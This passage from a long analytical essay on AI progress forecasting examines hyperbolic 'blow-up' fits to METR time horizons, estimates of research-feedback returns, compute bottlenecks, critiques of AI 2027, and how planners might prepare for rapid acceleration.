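As the model's slope b approaches the human slope of 0.38, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a slope of 0.58, and its line crosses the human line at 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40, and its line crosses at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

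That figure depends on a very small difference between two uncertain slopes. With the rounded values, raising the slope of Opus 4.5 from 0.40 to 0.41 while keeping its 50% horizon fixed shortens the crossing time about a thousandfold. The human line is also uncertain, because METR thinks the people it paid had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Their success rate at 16 hours was 22%. If better-motivated people would have managed 50%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 is 36 minutes.

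The fitted hyperbola put the blow-up on 2 September 2026 with METR's human results, 28 December 2026 with the 50% assumption and 16 April 2027 with an 80% assumption. Extending the trend in the models' slopes, which should measure the same approach to the blow-up, gives a date around 2029 with a wide margin of error. The horizon becomes infinite when a model's slope matches the human slope, even if both the people and the model almost always fail at very long tasks, so reaching any of these dates would mean less than it appears to.

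### Five series and one date

Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI at once: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. The article is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but it explains the statistical difficulty more clearly than many serious forecasts.

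Each of the five series had its own curve, y = A/(t_c − t) + B, but all shared the blow-up date t_c. The best-fitting date was always the latest one the search allowed. With a free constant B, the hyperbola approaches a straight line as t_c moves later, and straight lines fit most of the series well.

Pedersen then looked for series that a hyperbola fitted best at a finite blow-up date and found only one, the count of papers, which gave a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the date returned to the edge of the search range. Correcting three wrong MMLU scores did not change the date. The series for AI-written code had only two data points, so a curve with two adjustable constants fitted it perfectly whatever the blow-up date.

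The only series that sets the date therefore measures researchers' interest in AI rather than what AI can do. Choosing it for its finite date is also a form of the selective reporting discussed earlier.

### One break or continuing acceleration

Growth in AI capabilities has sped up since 2019, but it could have done so in a single step. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking doubling times like these. But so would a single increase in the growth rate around the start of 2024, because averages with later starting dates would include less of the slow period.

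A hyperbola fitted across a one-time jump in the growth rate can give a badly wrong blow-up date. Suppose that horizons grew threefold a year until the end of 2023 and tenfold a year afterwards. *METR Time Horizons* reports roughly these rates and attributes the faster one to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It predicts that this boost will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. At the start of 2026, a hyperbola fitted to average growth in 2022–2023 and in 2024–2025 would blow up in late October 2026, yet growth in this example never exceeds tenfold a year. By the start of 2028, the two latest averages would be equal, and the fit would no longer give a blow-up date.

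Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, extended Moss's analysis with a trend that could change slope once. The fitted break fell in early 2024, when the slope on the ability scale rose from 0.41 to 3.14. A method that weights models by how well they predict gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

A broader measure, the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, supports the same conclusion. It combines results from many benchmarks, and steady exponential progress appears in it as a roughly constant number of points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. If progress had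 kept accelerating, the second figure should have been higher.

Comparing only a few models can give a different impression from Epoch's trend, which is better evidence because it uses more models. The index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for o1, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, or by 9.5, 11.5 and 16 points a year, which looks like smooth acceleration. But each rate depends on just two models, and a model that was unusually strong for its date raises the rate before it and lowers the rate after it.

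The best recent case for continuing acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to unreleased models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4.

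We can turn these ratios into blow-up dates, although METR does not. Treat the index as the logarithm of a growing quantity, and let R be the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one. The middles of the two periods, March 2024 to October 2025 and October 2025 to October 2026, are about 15.5 months apart. If growth is hyperbolic, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls along a straight line, so the blow-up comes 15.5/(R − 1) months after the middle of the second period. A ratio of 1.9 gives September 2027, and the ends of its interval give December 2026 and November 2028. A ratio of 1.1 gives 2039. But all the ratios are also compatible with progress having moved to a faster steady rate in late 2025, in which case there would be no blow-up.

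*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models could show one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is some evidence that the pace was still increasing, though the change is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which would make further acceleration more plausible. It also says that other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

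Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real work is messier than tests that a computer can mark, so the horizons for the two may grow at different rates. If so, a blow-up date fitted to one horizon would be weak evidence about the other.

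More time would help distinguish a single break from a hyperbola, but only with measurements on much longer tasks. If the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes 4.3 months, each later doubling would also take 4.3 months after a single break, while in a hyperbola with m = 3 each would take 0.79 times as long as the one before. Three doublings would then take 12.9 months after a break and 10.4 months in the hyperbola. A measurement that is off by a factor of two is off by a whole doubling, so it could easily hide that difference of 2.5 months. Six doublings would take 25.8 months after a break and 15.6 in the hyperbola, a clear difference even with such errors. By then the horizon would be 1,024 hours, and METR would need reliable human times for tasks that take a person about six months of full-time work.

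## Estimating acceleration from research feedback

The measurements do not show how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself, so researchers have also tried to estimate the exponent e from its causes, which are the returns to research labour and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have modelled both effects since the 1990s.

### Research labour against harder ideas

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, use an equation called an idea production function. Let y be the quality of AI software and L the amount of effective research labour. Then, apart from a constant,

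dy/dt = y^(1−β) L^λ

As before, λ measures the returns to research labour and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by y gives the growth rate, g = y^(−β) L^λ. Chan's group takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If labour doubles and the software stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^1.40, or 2.64. If the software doubles in quality and labour stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−1.01), or 0.497, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

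Once AI does all the research, both changes happen together. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to y. Each doubling of y then multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 × 0.497, or 1.31. The growth equation becomes dy/dt = a y^(1+λ−β), so e = λ − β = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39.

The seventeen months quoted earlier come from asking when progress would be ten times as fast as today. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, y has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a doubling ratio of 0.76, the nine take

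4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The seventeen months start only once AI does all the research, and the calculation assumes the equation still holds when software is 512 times as good as it is now.

### Measuring the returns ratio

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, so researchers usually report the returns ratio, λ/β, for which the threshold is 1. They can estimate it from a period of steady growth. If software quality and research labour both grow at constant rates, the growth rate y^(−β) L^λ stays constant, so the two effects must cancel. This gives

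λ/β = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research input

For example, if software quality doubles every 18 months while research effort doubles every 24, the ratio is 24/18, or 1.33.

Chan's group takes its values from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published with Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by the number of published papers in each of three fields, and software quality by how little computing a model needs to reach a given performance. The table gives their 90% credible intervals and the times to blow-up for both ends of each interval, all calculated with β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

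| Field | Returns ratio, 90% interval | Blow-up at the low end | Blow-up at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | never | 8.4 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 | never | 6.5 months |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 95 months | 5.7 months |

The 74% probability of a blow-up and the 1/t tail described earlier come from the interval from 0.727 to 2.094. That interval is for computer vision only, whereas e = 0.39 uses averages over all three fields. The interval for language models looks more relevant and lies entirely above 1, but it still allows blow-up times from six months to eight years.

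Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of research input, using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If staff account for the remaining third, total input grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so the ratio of its growth to that of input is 0.96, compared with a central estimate of 1.89 for language models when they measured input by counting papers. Whether growth is estimated to accelerate or slow therefore depends on which of two reasonable measures of research effort is used.

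Neither measure counts everyone who contributes. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work, and OpenAI's budget leaves out academic research in general. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise the ratio. But adding every computer vision paper would also include much work that never helped language models.

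The output is just as hard to measure. The number of AI researchers that a computer can run depends on how efficiently it runs a model, yet most estimates use the efficiency of training one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, first estimates running efficiency from the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions. This efficiency grew at a rate of 1.17 a year and staff at leading laboratories at about 0.86, which would give a ratio of 1.36. Because the efficiency estimate relies on few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates from training. This lowers the rate to 0.92 and the ratio to 1.07, with a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.45 to 2.52.

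Other published estimates do little to narrow this down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, with estimates from 1 to 4. A later study by Davidson and Tom Houlden gives a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so they are not independent. Computer chess has some of the best data, because program ratings provide a series of measurements instead of one average rate. The ratio for chess is 0.83, below the threshold.

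### Why the ratio does not settle the date

Even an exact returns ratio, λ/β, would not determine e, which is λ − β. The condition for steady growth involves only the ratio, so λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit a steady history exactly as well as 0.70 and 0.505 do. Both pairs have a ratio of 1.386, but e is 0.39 for the first and 0.195 for the second. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the blow-up is 19 months away for the first pair and about 36 for the second. To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need data from periods in which growth sped up or slowed down, but for most fields of AI they have only an average rate of software progress.

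The λ value of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although economists usually expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to the limited data. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than its two parts. A reliable ratio would help answer whether a blow-up is possible, but the seventeen-month calculation uses the parts themselves. If λ is at most 1 and the ratio stays at 1.386, e is at most 0.28 and the blow-up is at least 26 months away.

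### Compute, data and tasks that take time

The production function has only one input, labour, but AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider what happens if the supply of computers stays fixed while AI labour grows. In their intermediate case, more labour always helps, but a 1% increase in labour raises research input by only a third of a percent. The ratio then has to exceed 3 instead of 1. None of their central estimates exceeds 3, and for language models only the very top of the interval does.

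Stronger dependence on computing would remove the blow-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which labour cannot fully replace compute. Under one plausible parameter setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. The speed-up would also be temporary, because research input could rise no further while ideas kept getting harder to find. With β = 1.01, the growth rate would return to today's level once software had improved about 30-fold.

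The evidence on which case is right depends on whether useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of an economic model. In the version that ignores the size of experiments, labour can substitute for compute. In the version that requires large experiments, the two inputs are strong complements, so extra labour soon achieves little without extra compute. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. Researchers would have to get better at predicting how large models will perform from experiments on small ones, which they can already do to some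 extent.

The historical returns ratio may also be too high because compute was growing quickly when researchers measured it. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind current language models, which gives large gains in big training runs but fairly modest ones in small runs. If compute stopped growing, fewer such improvements would be useful. However, most estimates leave out progress made after a model's initial training, and including it would raise the ratio. Chan's group also expects the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can partly replace this text by generating solutions and checking them. The same approach may work in AI research itself, but biology often requires slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

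Research also takes time, however many researchers there are. The same group estimates that at full automation, one developer's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. If L rose a thousandfold, the production function with λ = 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software would double in quality every 12 minutes. But a large training run can take three months or more. The seventeen-month calculation avoids this result by starting from today's pace, not the pace the equation would give for the larger workforce. And if every round of improvement needs some minimum time, there is no blow-up, as Ord shows with the generation time.

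Finally, some research tasks may remain beyond AI. In Tadepalli's model, a blow-up requires AI labour to become efficient fast enough and the share of tasks that only humans can do to shrink fast enough. He estimates how fast that share shrinks from METR's time horizons and task lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. On his central estimates, the share shrinks more than fast enough, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Across 200,000 random draws from the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly does not present that figure as the probability of an explosion. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and including it could only make an explosion harder.

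### Doubling ratios set by judgement

Some forecasters skip the production function and choose the doubling ratio s directly. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its supporting models extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the level of a "superhuman coder". Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The superexponential curve is a hyperbola with s = 0.9 and e of about 0.15.

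The project's forecasters gave several reasons for expecting shorter doublings. They thought that someone who can do a week-long task needs few new skills for a year-long one, so the step from a week to a year might be about half as hard as the step from an hour to a week. They also pointed to METR's shorter doubling time since 2024 and argued that companies now release models sooner after training them.

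A computational physicist who went through the model's code found these reasons weak. AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks, so longer tasks might get harder to learn instead of easier. The recent acceleration could be a single jump, and many other accelerating curves would also fit it. The argument about release dates supports the opposite conclusion, because if older models waited longer before release, their true dates were earlier and progress since then was slower than the chart suggests.

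The most serious criticism concerned the fixed 10% reduction in each successive doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon and whatever level counts as superhuman. If the target is a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, the curve reaches it in 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes and in 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. Under exponential growth, the lower starting point would add more than 13 years. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody who measured a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would assume the same doubling time. But it shows that the forecast depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the ratio, and the original model treated the ratio as certain.

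One of the model's authors checked the critique for errors before it appeared. He disagreed with it on method but accepted some of its points, and agreed to drop the argument about release dates. His revised model also treats the ratio as uncertain. This is an improvement, since a fixed ratio hides the main reason for doubting the date, but the distribution that replaces it still comes from the forecaster's judgement.

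The web page for the AI Futures Project's later timelines model lets visitors change the ratio and see the effect. With the default settings, raising the ratio from 0.92 to 1 moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings that the model's makers chose to match a 2027 scenario, raising it from 0.85 to 1 moves the arrival from December 2027 to November 2034. The second case still has a finite date because the model forecasts when AI will pass a certain level, and exponential growth also passes that level eventually.

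The main argument for a ratio below 1 is now that the horizon must become infinite at some point, and exponential growth can't make it infinite. If an AI system can eventually do any task that people can do, with at least 80% reliability, its 80% horizon has no upper limit. One reply is that long tasks contain many steps as well as being difficult. If a system has a 0.1% chance of an irreparable mistake in each hour of work, its 80% horizon is about 220 hours, however intelligent it is. Even if the horizon does become infinite, its doubling times need not be getting shorter today. A horizon that becomes infinite in 2040 must grow faster than exponentially at some stage before then, but that stage may not have started, and the argument gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 0.92 to one of 0.99.

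### Evidence from inside the laboratories

By 2026 AI was doing enough research for companies to measure its contribution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August.

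These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work, but they can't be converted directly into a research speedup. Suppose that the 26% of work at Anthropic needed no human time and that AI labour was unlimited. In Tadepalli's model, if every kind of task is needed in a fixed proportion, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. The limit is 2.2 times with his central assumption about how far progress on some tasks can make up for delays on others, and 5.9 times with his most flexible one. Anthropic rated 378 categories of work but published only totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks remain with humans or how much those tasks slow the rest.

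Li and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI's agents. Running time does not measure effective research labour, let alone the exponent e. OpenAI also reports that more compute contributed to the increase in activity, and that people still have to steer the work. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration is closer to what a forecaster needs. But it concerns how much faster research has become, whereas e depends on how much faster it would become with each further improvement in the AI.

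Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists address that relationship in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), which asks when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that the productivity gains are still too small to sustain this acceleration, though those from newer systems are probably close to the threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill are more cautious in a note on their paper (METR, 2026). The most uncertain link in their model is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and they describe their parameter estimates as "very loose". They do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, but they do not claim to have found one.

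Ramez Naam reports slow progress on real tasks inside OpenAI over four months in which AI was doing more of the research, which is some evidence against strong feedback. But four months is a short time for better research to produce better models, and the amount of AI research could grow a great deal before the effect became visible.

The evidence constrains e better from above than from below. At the top of the interval for language models, e is about 2.2 and the blow-up comes after 5.7 months. A larger e would hardly bring it closer, because the first doubling alone takes 4.5 months. At the bottom, e may be zero or negative, especially if experiments need more compute. A better estimate of efficiency would help most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But the central ratio, 1.07,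 is so close to the threshold of 1 that the error would have to shrink to about a thirteenth of its present size before the 95% interval excluded 1.

Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments over further analysis of historical trends. A company could, for example, give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of compute and compare how many useful improvements they find. This would directly test whether labour can replace compute, although the largest training runs are too expensive for most outside researchers to include. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues say this information is necessary for better estimates of the returns ratio.

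## What an unlocated date implies for AI forecasts

Experiments like these may take years, and people will keep making forecasts in the meantime. Neither the measurements of AI progress nor the estimates of research feedback locate a blow-up date. People commonly make three mistaken arguments from this kind of evidence. In one they trust a fitted date too much, and in the other two they dismiss early dates too easily.

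### Treating a fitted date as the date of transformation

Suppose someone fits a hyperbola to a measure of AI progress and announces that AI will transform the world on the blow-up date. Four things have to be true:

1. The hyperbola fits the measurements better than curves without a blow-up do.
2. The data or some other evidence determine the exponent well enough to fix the date.
3. The growth law holds until close to that date.
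4. AI becomes transformative when the measure becomes infinite.

METR's time horizons do not clearly meet the first condition, since an exponential fits them about as well as a hyperbola does. The second condition matters even if growth is hyperbolic, because the time left before the blow-up depends on m. At a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the blow-up is 6.5 months away if m = 1 and 65 months away if m = 10. World population shows that the third condition can fail, since it followed its hyperbola for centuries and then departed from it within a generation.

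The fourth condition gets the least attention. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey discusses applying Sornette's log-periodic formula to METR's horizons, and interprets the critical time as the date when the length of the longest task AI can complete stops being a finite, meaningful number. But Runchey requires an exponent between 0 and 1, which would keep the horizon finite on that date, as prices are in Sornette's model.

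Even if the horizon became infinite, it might do so for only one kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is around 20 times as long on large, easy-to-check programming tasks as on METR's tasks, but only a third to a half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies.

A rough blow-up date would indicate when AI will reach most large finite levels only if the feedback exponent e is large, so it is better to forecast those levels directly.

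### Dismissing early dates because the data show no blow-up

An exponential fits the data as well as an accelerating curve does, so these fits provide no evidence of acceleration. The opposite argument concludes from this that we can ignore the possibility of a blow-up in the next few years, but that follows only if the data would probably have revealed one approaching.

In the 15-reading example, the true blow-up comes 3.5 years after the last reading. Only about 19% of noisy records generated from that hyperbola would show statistically significant acceleration. About 2.5% of records from an exponential would also show it, by chance. A record without significant acceleration is therefore 81% likely if the blow-up is coming and 97.5% likely if growth is exponential. After seeing such a record, a forecaster who began with a 30% probability for the blow-up and 70% for the exponential should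 still give the blow-up a 26% probability.

Dismissing an early blow-up is justified only for some dates. The same readings are strong evidence against a blow-up two years after mid-record, but they slightly favour one at three years over no blow-up at all. A forecaster therefore has to check which early dates the likelihood excludes.

A better reason to doubt early dates is that simple growth laws often work, and an exponential has one parameter fewer than a singularity model. This is a reasonable prior, but forecasters should state it as a prior, because data this noisy will hardly change it.

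### Reading a long wait into an infinite mean

Because nobody can rule out very weak feedback, the mean wait can be infinite, and it is tempting to conclude that any blow-up is probably far away. But the typical wait may still be short. In Li and colleagues' illustration, where the mean is infinite, the chance of a blow-up within 12 months is about 25%. (The illustration assumes that AI already does all the research, so the 12 months start then.)

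Decisions should often depend on the expected harm or benefit, not the expected number of months until the blow-up. A blow-up in 1,000 years and one in 10,000 years call for almost the same preparations today, but replacing one with the other in a forecast greatly changes the mean date.

### Forecasting a threshold

A threshold date is the date when a quantity reaches a stated finite level, such as a thousand times its present size. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so if each doubling takes no longer than 4.5 months, the rise takes at most 45 months. This limit holds for every curve whose growth stays steady or accelerates, whether or not it blows up.

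For a hyperbola we can calculate the wait exactly. Each doubling multiplies the remaining time by 2^(−1/m). After ten doublings, a fraction 2^(−10/m) of the original time T remains, so

wait for ten doublings = T (1 − 2^(−10/m))

At a current growth rate of one doubling per 4.5 months, T = 6.49m months. The table also includes two cases of slowing growth, calculated from the same growth equation with a negative e.

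| Feedback exponent e | Divergence exponent m | Months to blow-up | Months to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.39 | 2.56 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65 | 32.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 649 | 43.5 |
| 0 (exponential) | none | never | 45 |
| −0.1 | none | never | 65 |
| −0.39 | none | never | 232 |

(The 4.5 months describe today's growth rate here. The earlier figure of 17.7 months for a thousandfold rise at e = 0.39 assumed that the next doubling would take 4.5 months.)

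As e falls from 0.1 to zero, the blow-up moves from 65 months away to never, but the threshold moves only from 32.5 months to 45. Forecasting the threshold date therefore requires a good estimate of the current growth rate, but not enough data to distinguish a very late blow-up from none. With the standard error from the 15-reading example, the 45-month estimate at e = 0 has a 95% range of about 39 to 53 months.

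If growth can slow, the wait has no upper limit. At e = −0.39 the wait is more than 19 years, and progress may also level off and never reach the threshold. A forecaster who gives a latest date is therefore assuming that growth will not slow before then. Support for that assumption has to come from outside the fitted curve, for example from the supply of computers and training data.

Lower thresholds are easier to date. An eightfold rise takes 9.2 months at e = 0.39 and 13.5 months under exponential growth, whereas a millionfold rise takes about 17 months in the first case and 90 months in the second.

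The level itself needs a precise definition. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A time horizon is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research reports a 20-fold gap between kinds of task, which equals about 19 months of growth at one doubling every 4.5 months.

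The forecast date also depends on how success is defined. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculates when the 80% horizon will reach one month. On a straight-line trend, this happens in February 2029 for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but not until October 2030 for tasks chosen at random, because the hardest ones lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR got much longer 80% horizons from a similar analysis, so the size of the gap between these dates is also uncertain.

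### Averaging over curves

Turning these waits into a forecast requires a probability for each exponent and each curve shape. METR's horizons give little help in choosing the shape. Moss writes "Your priors rule here" after comparing four shapes.

The next table shows the effect of these choices. The first two columns of waits use the prior for the exponent from Li and colleagues' illustration, including the cases where growth slows. The last column gives 20% probability, as an example, to a ceiling on growth somewhere below the thousandfold level, and 80% to the same prior.

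| Percentile | Months to blow-up | Months to ten doublings | Months to ten doublings, with a 20% chance of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 25th | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 50th | 27 | 22 | 31 |
| 75th | never | 46 | 120 |
| 95th | never | 136 | never |

Including the possible ceiling moves the 25th percentile by only two months but the 75th by about six years. Leaving it out would have made the range look much narrower at the late end, and readers could not have seen why. The average should include a possible break in the trend for the same reason. For example, if the current pace lasted another year and then halved, ten doublings would take 78 months.

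Percentiles also avoid confusion about what a single year means. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, had moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario's release. The scenario kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year. When a distribution has a long late tail, its most likely year usually comes before its median, so the title could make the forecast look earlier than it was.

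### The case for simply extending the trend

Scott Alexander defends a much simpler approach in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agrees with the common criticism of AI forecasts that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that people repeatedly expect this too soon. Year after year, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing. His main example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons, and the next model to appear exceeded that curve.

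Alexander thinks it is best to model whatever produces the trend. For people who can't, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will typically continue for about as long as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *x*/(*a* + *x*) chance of ending within the next *x* years. If modern AI progress began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the formula gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that it ends within the next two.

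This is a useful check on confident predictions that progress is about to stall. But the result depends on when the trend began, and Alexander's rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If the faster growth that began around early 2024 is a new trend, it has lasted about two and a half years and has a 44% chance of ending within two more. It has a 40% chance of lasting another 45 months, the time needed for ten exponential doublings, compared with 65% if we count from 2019.

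Lindy's law also doesn't predict how a trend will end. Growth could slow down, or it could speed up and reach the threshold early. So the law can help forecasters decide how much probability to put on the exponential trend continuing, but not how to divide the rest between acceleration and slowdown.

### Checking a forecast against events

Before publishing a forecast, a forecaster can test the method on past data, usually by hiding the latest year, fitting the model to the rest, and checking whether the hidden values fall inside the predicted ranges about as often as they should. Repeating this from several starting points shows whether the errors tend to go in one direction, as they did when Roodman tested his model of world output. But the tests overlap, so ten of them contain much less information than ten separate histories would. A method that predicts one year well may also fail over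 ten doublings.

Simulation can show whether a data set could distinguish between growth models. The forecaster generates artificial records from a hyperbola, an exponential, a broken trend and an S-curve, then fits every model to every record. If the wrong model often fits best, a good fit to the real data is weak evidence for any of them. Moss's inconclusive attempt to fit a finite-time singularity would be easier to interpret alongside such a test.

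Later data should be able to prove a forecast wrong. Runchey complains that METR states no condition under which it would abandon its exponential, and prefers Sornette's formula because it includes a critical date. Asking for such a condition is reasonable, but a blow-up date is a poor way to provide one. Runchey admits that METR's record is too short to fit the formula's seven parameters, and waiting can never disprove a date range with no upper end. Even a plain exponential with a stated error gives a prediction about the next model that could fail within months.

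Intermediate predictions are another way to find out sooner whether a forecast is on track. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction, but says the prediction would have been better with more precise terms and forecasts of some earlier steps. The article then tries to supply those steps by describing what progress up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to come true.

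The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* against events. Second Thoughts reports that the project estimated overall progress at 65% of what the scenario predicted, but uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up work, at only 17%. The 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80% and has since risen above the prediction, according to a reply from the scenario's side. A single grade would have hidden the shortfall in uplift, the measure that matters most for feedback.

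The project's dates have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

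Large revisions do not show that the group is forecasting badly. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed, and a forecaster should change the model when something that unlikely happens. But METR estimated that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The date moved by three years after this one imprecise assessment, which suggests that the next assessment could move it a long way again. The group's several methods of extrapolation all pointed to rapid acceleration, but they shared much of the same evidence.

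### Planning when the warning may be short

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because progress would then outpace normal policymaking. On the hyperbola with e = 0.39, for example, the growth rate after 12 months is 3.6 times what it was at the start, and doublings take less than six weeks. The acceleration might be obvious by then, but the thousandfold level is only three and a half months away.

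Suppose a planner needs a safeguard that takes 18 months to set up and has to be ready before AI reaches that level. Under Li and colleagues' prior, without the added ceiling, the safeguard has a 42% chance of being too late even if work starts immediately. If the planner first waits a year for better data, that chance rises to 61%. The extra data would have to be very valuable to justify waiting, even though the planner cannot say when the blow-up will come or whether there will be one.

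Starting everything now would also be a mistake. Chan and colleagues warn about the harm of delaying useful progress, and about badly designed powers that might let a government slow every company except one it favours. A sensible compromise is to begin with steps that are slow to set up but easy to keep ready, such as legal safeguards and emergency plans. Chan's group also suggests developing ways to pause particular AI research jobs in data centres. More burdensome measures can wait for a trigger agreed in advance, such as a certain doubling time or share of research done by AI.

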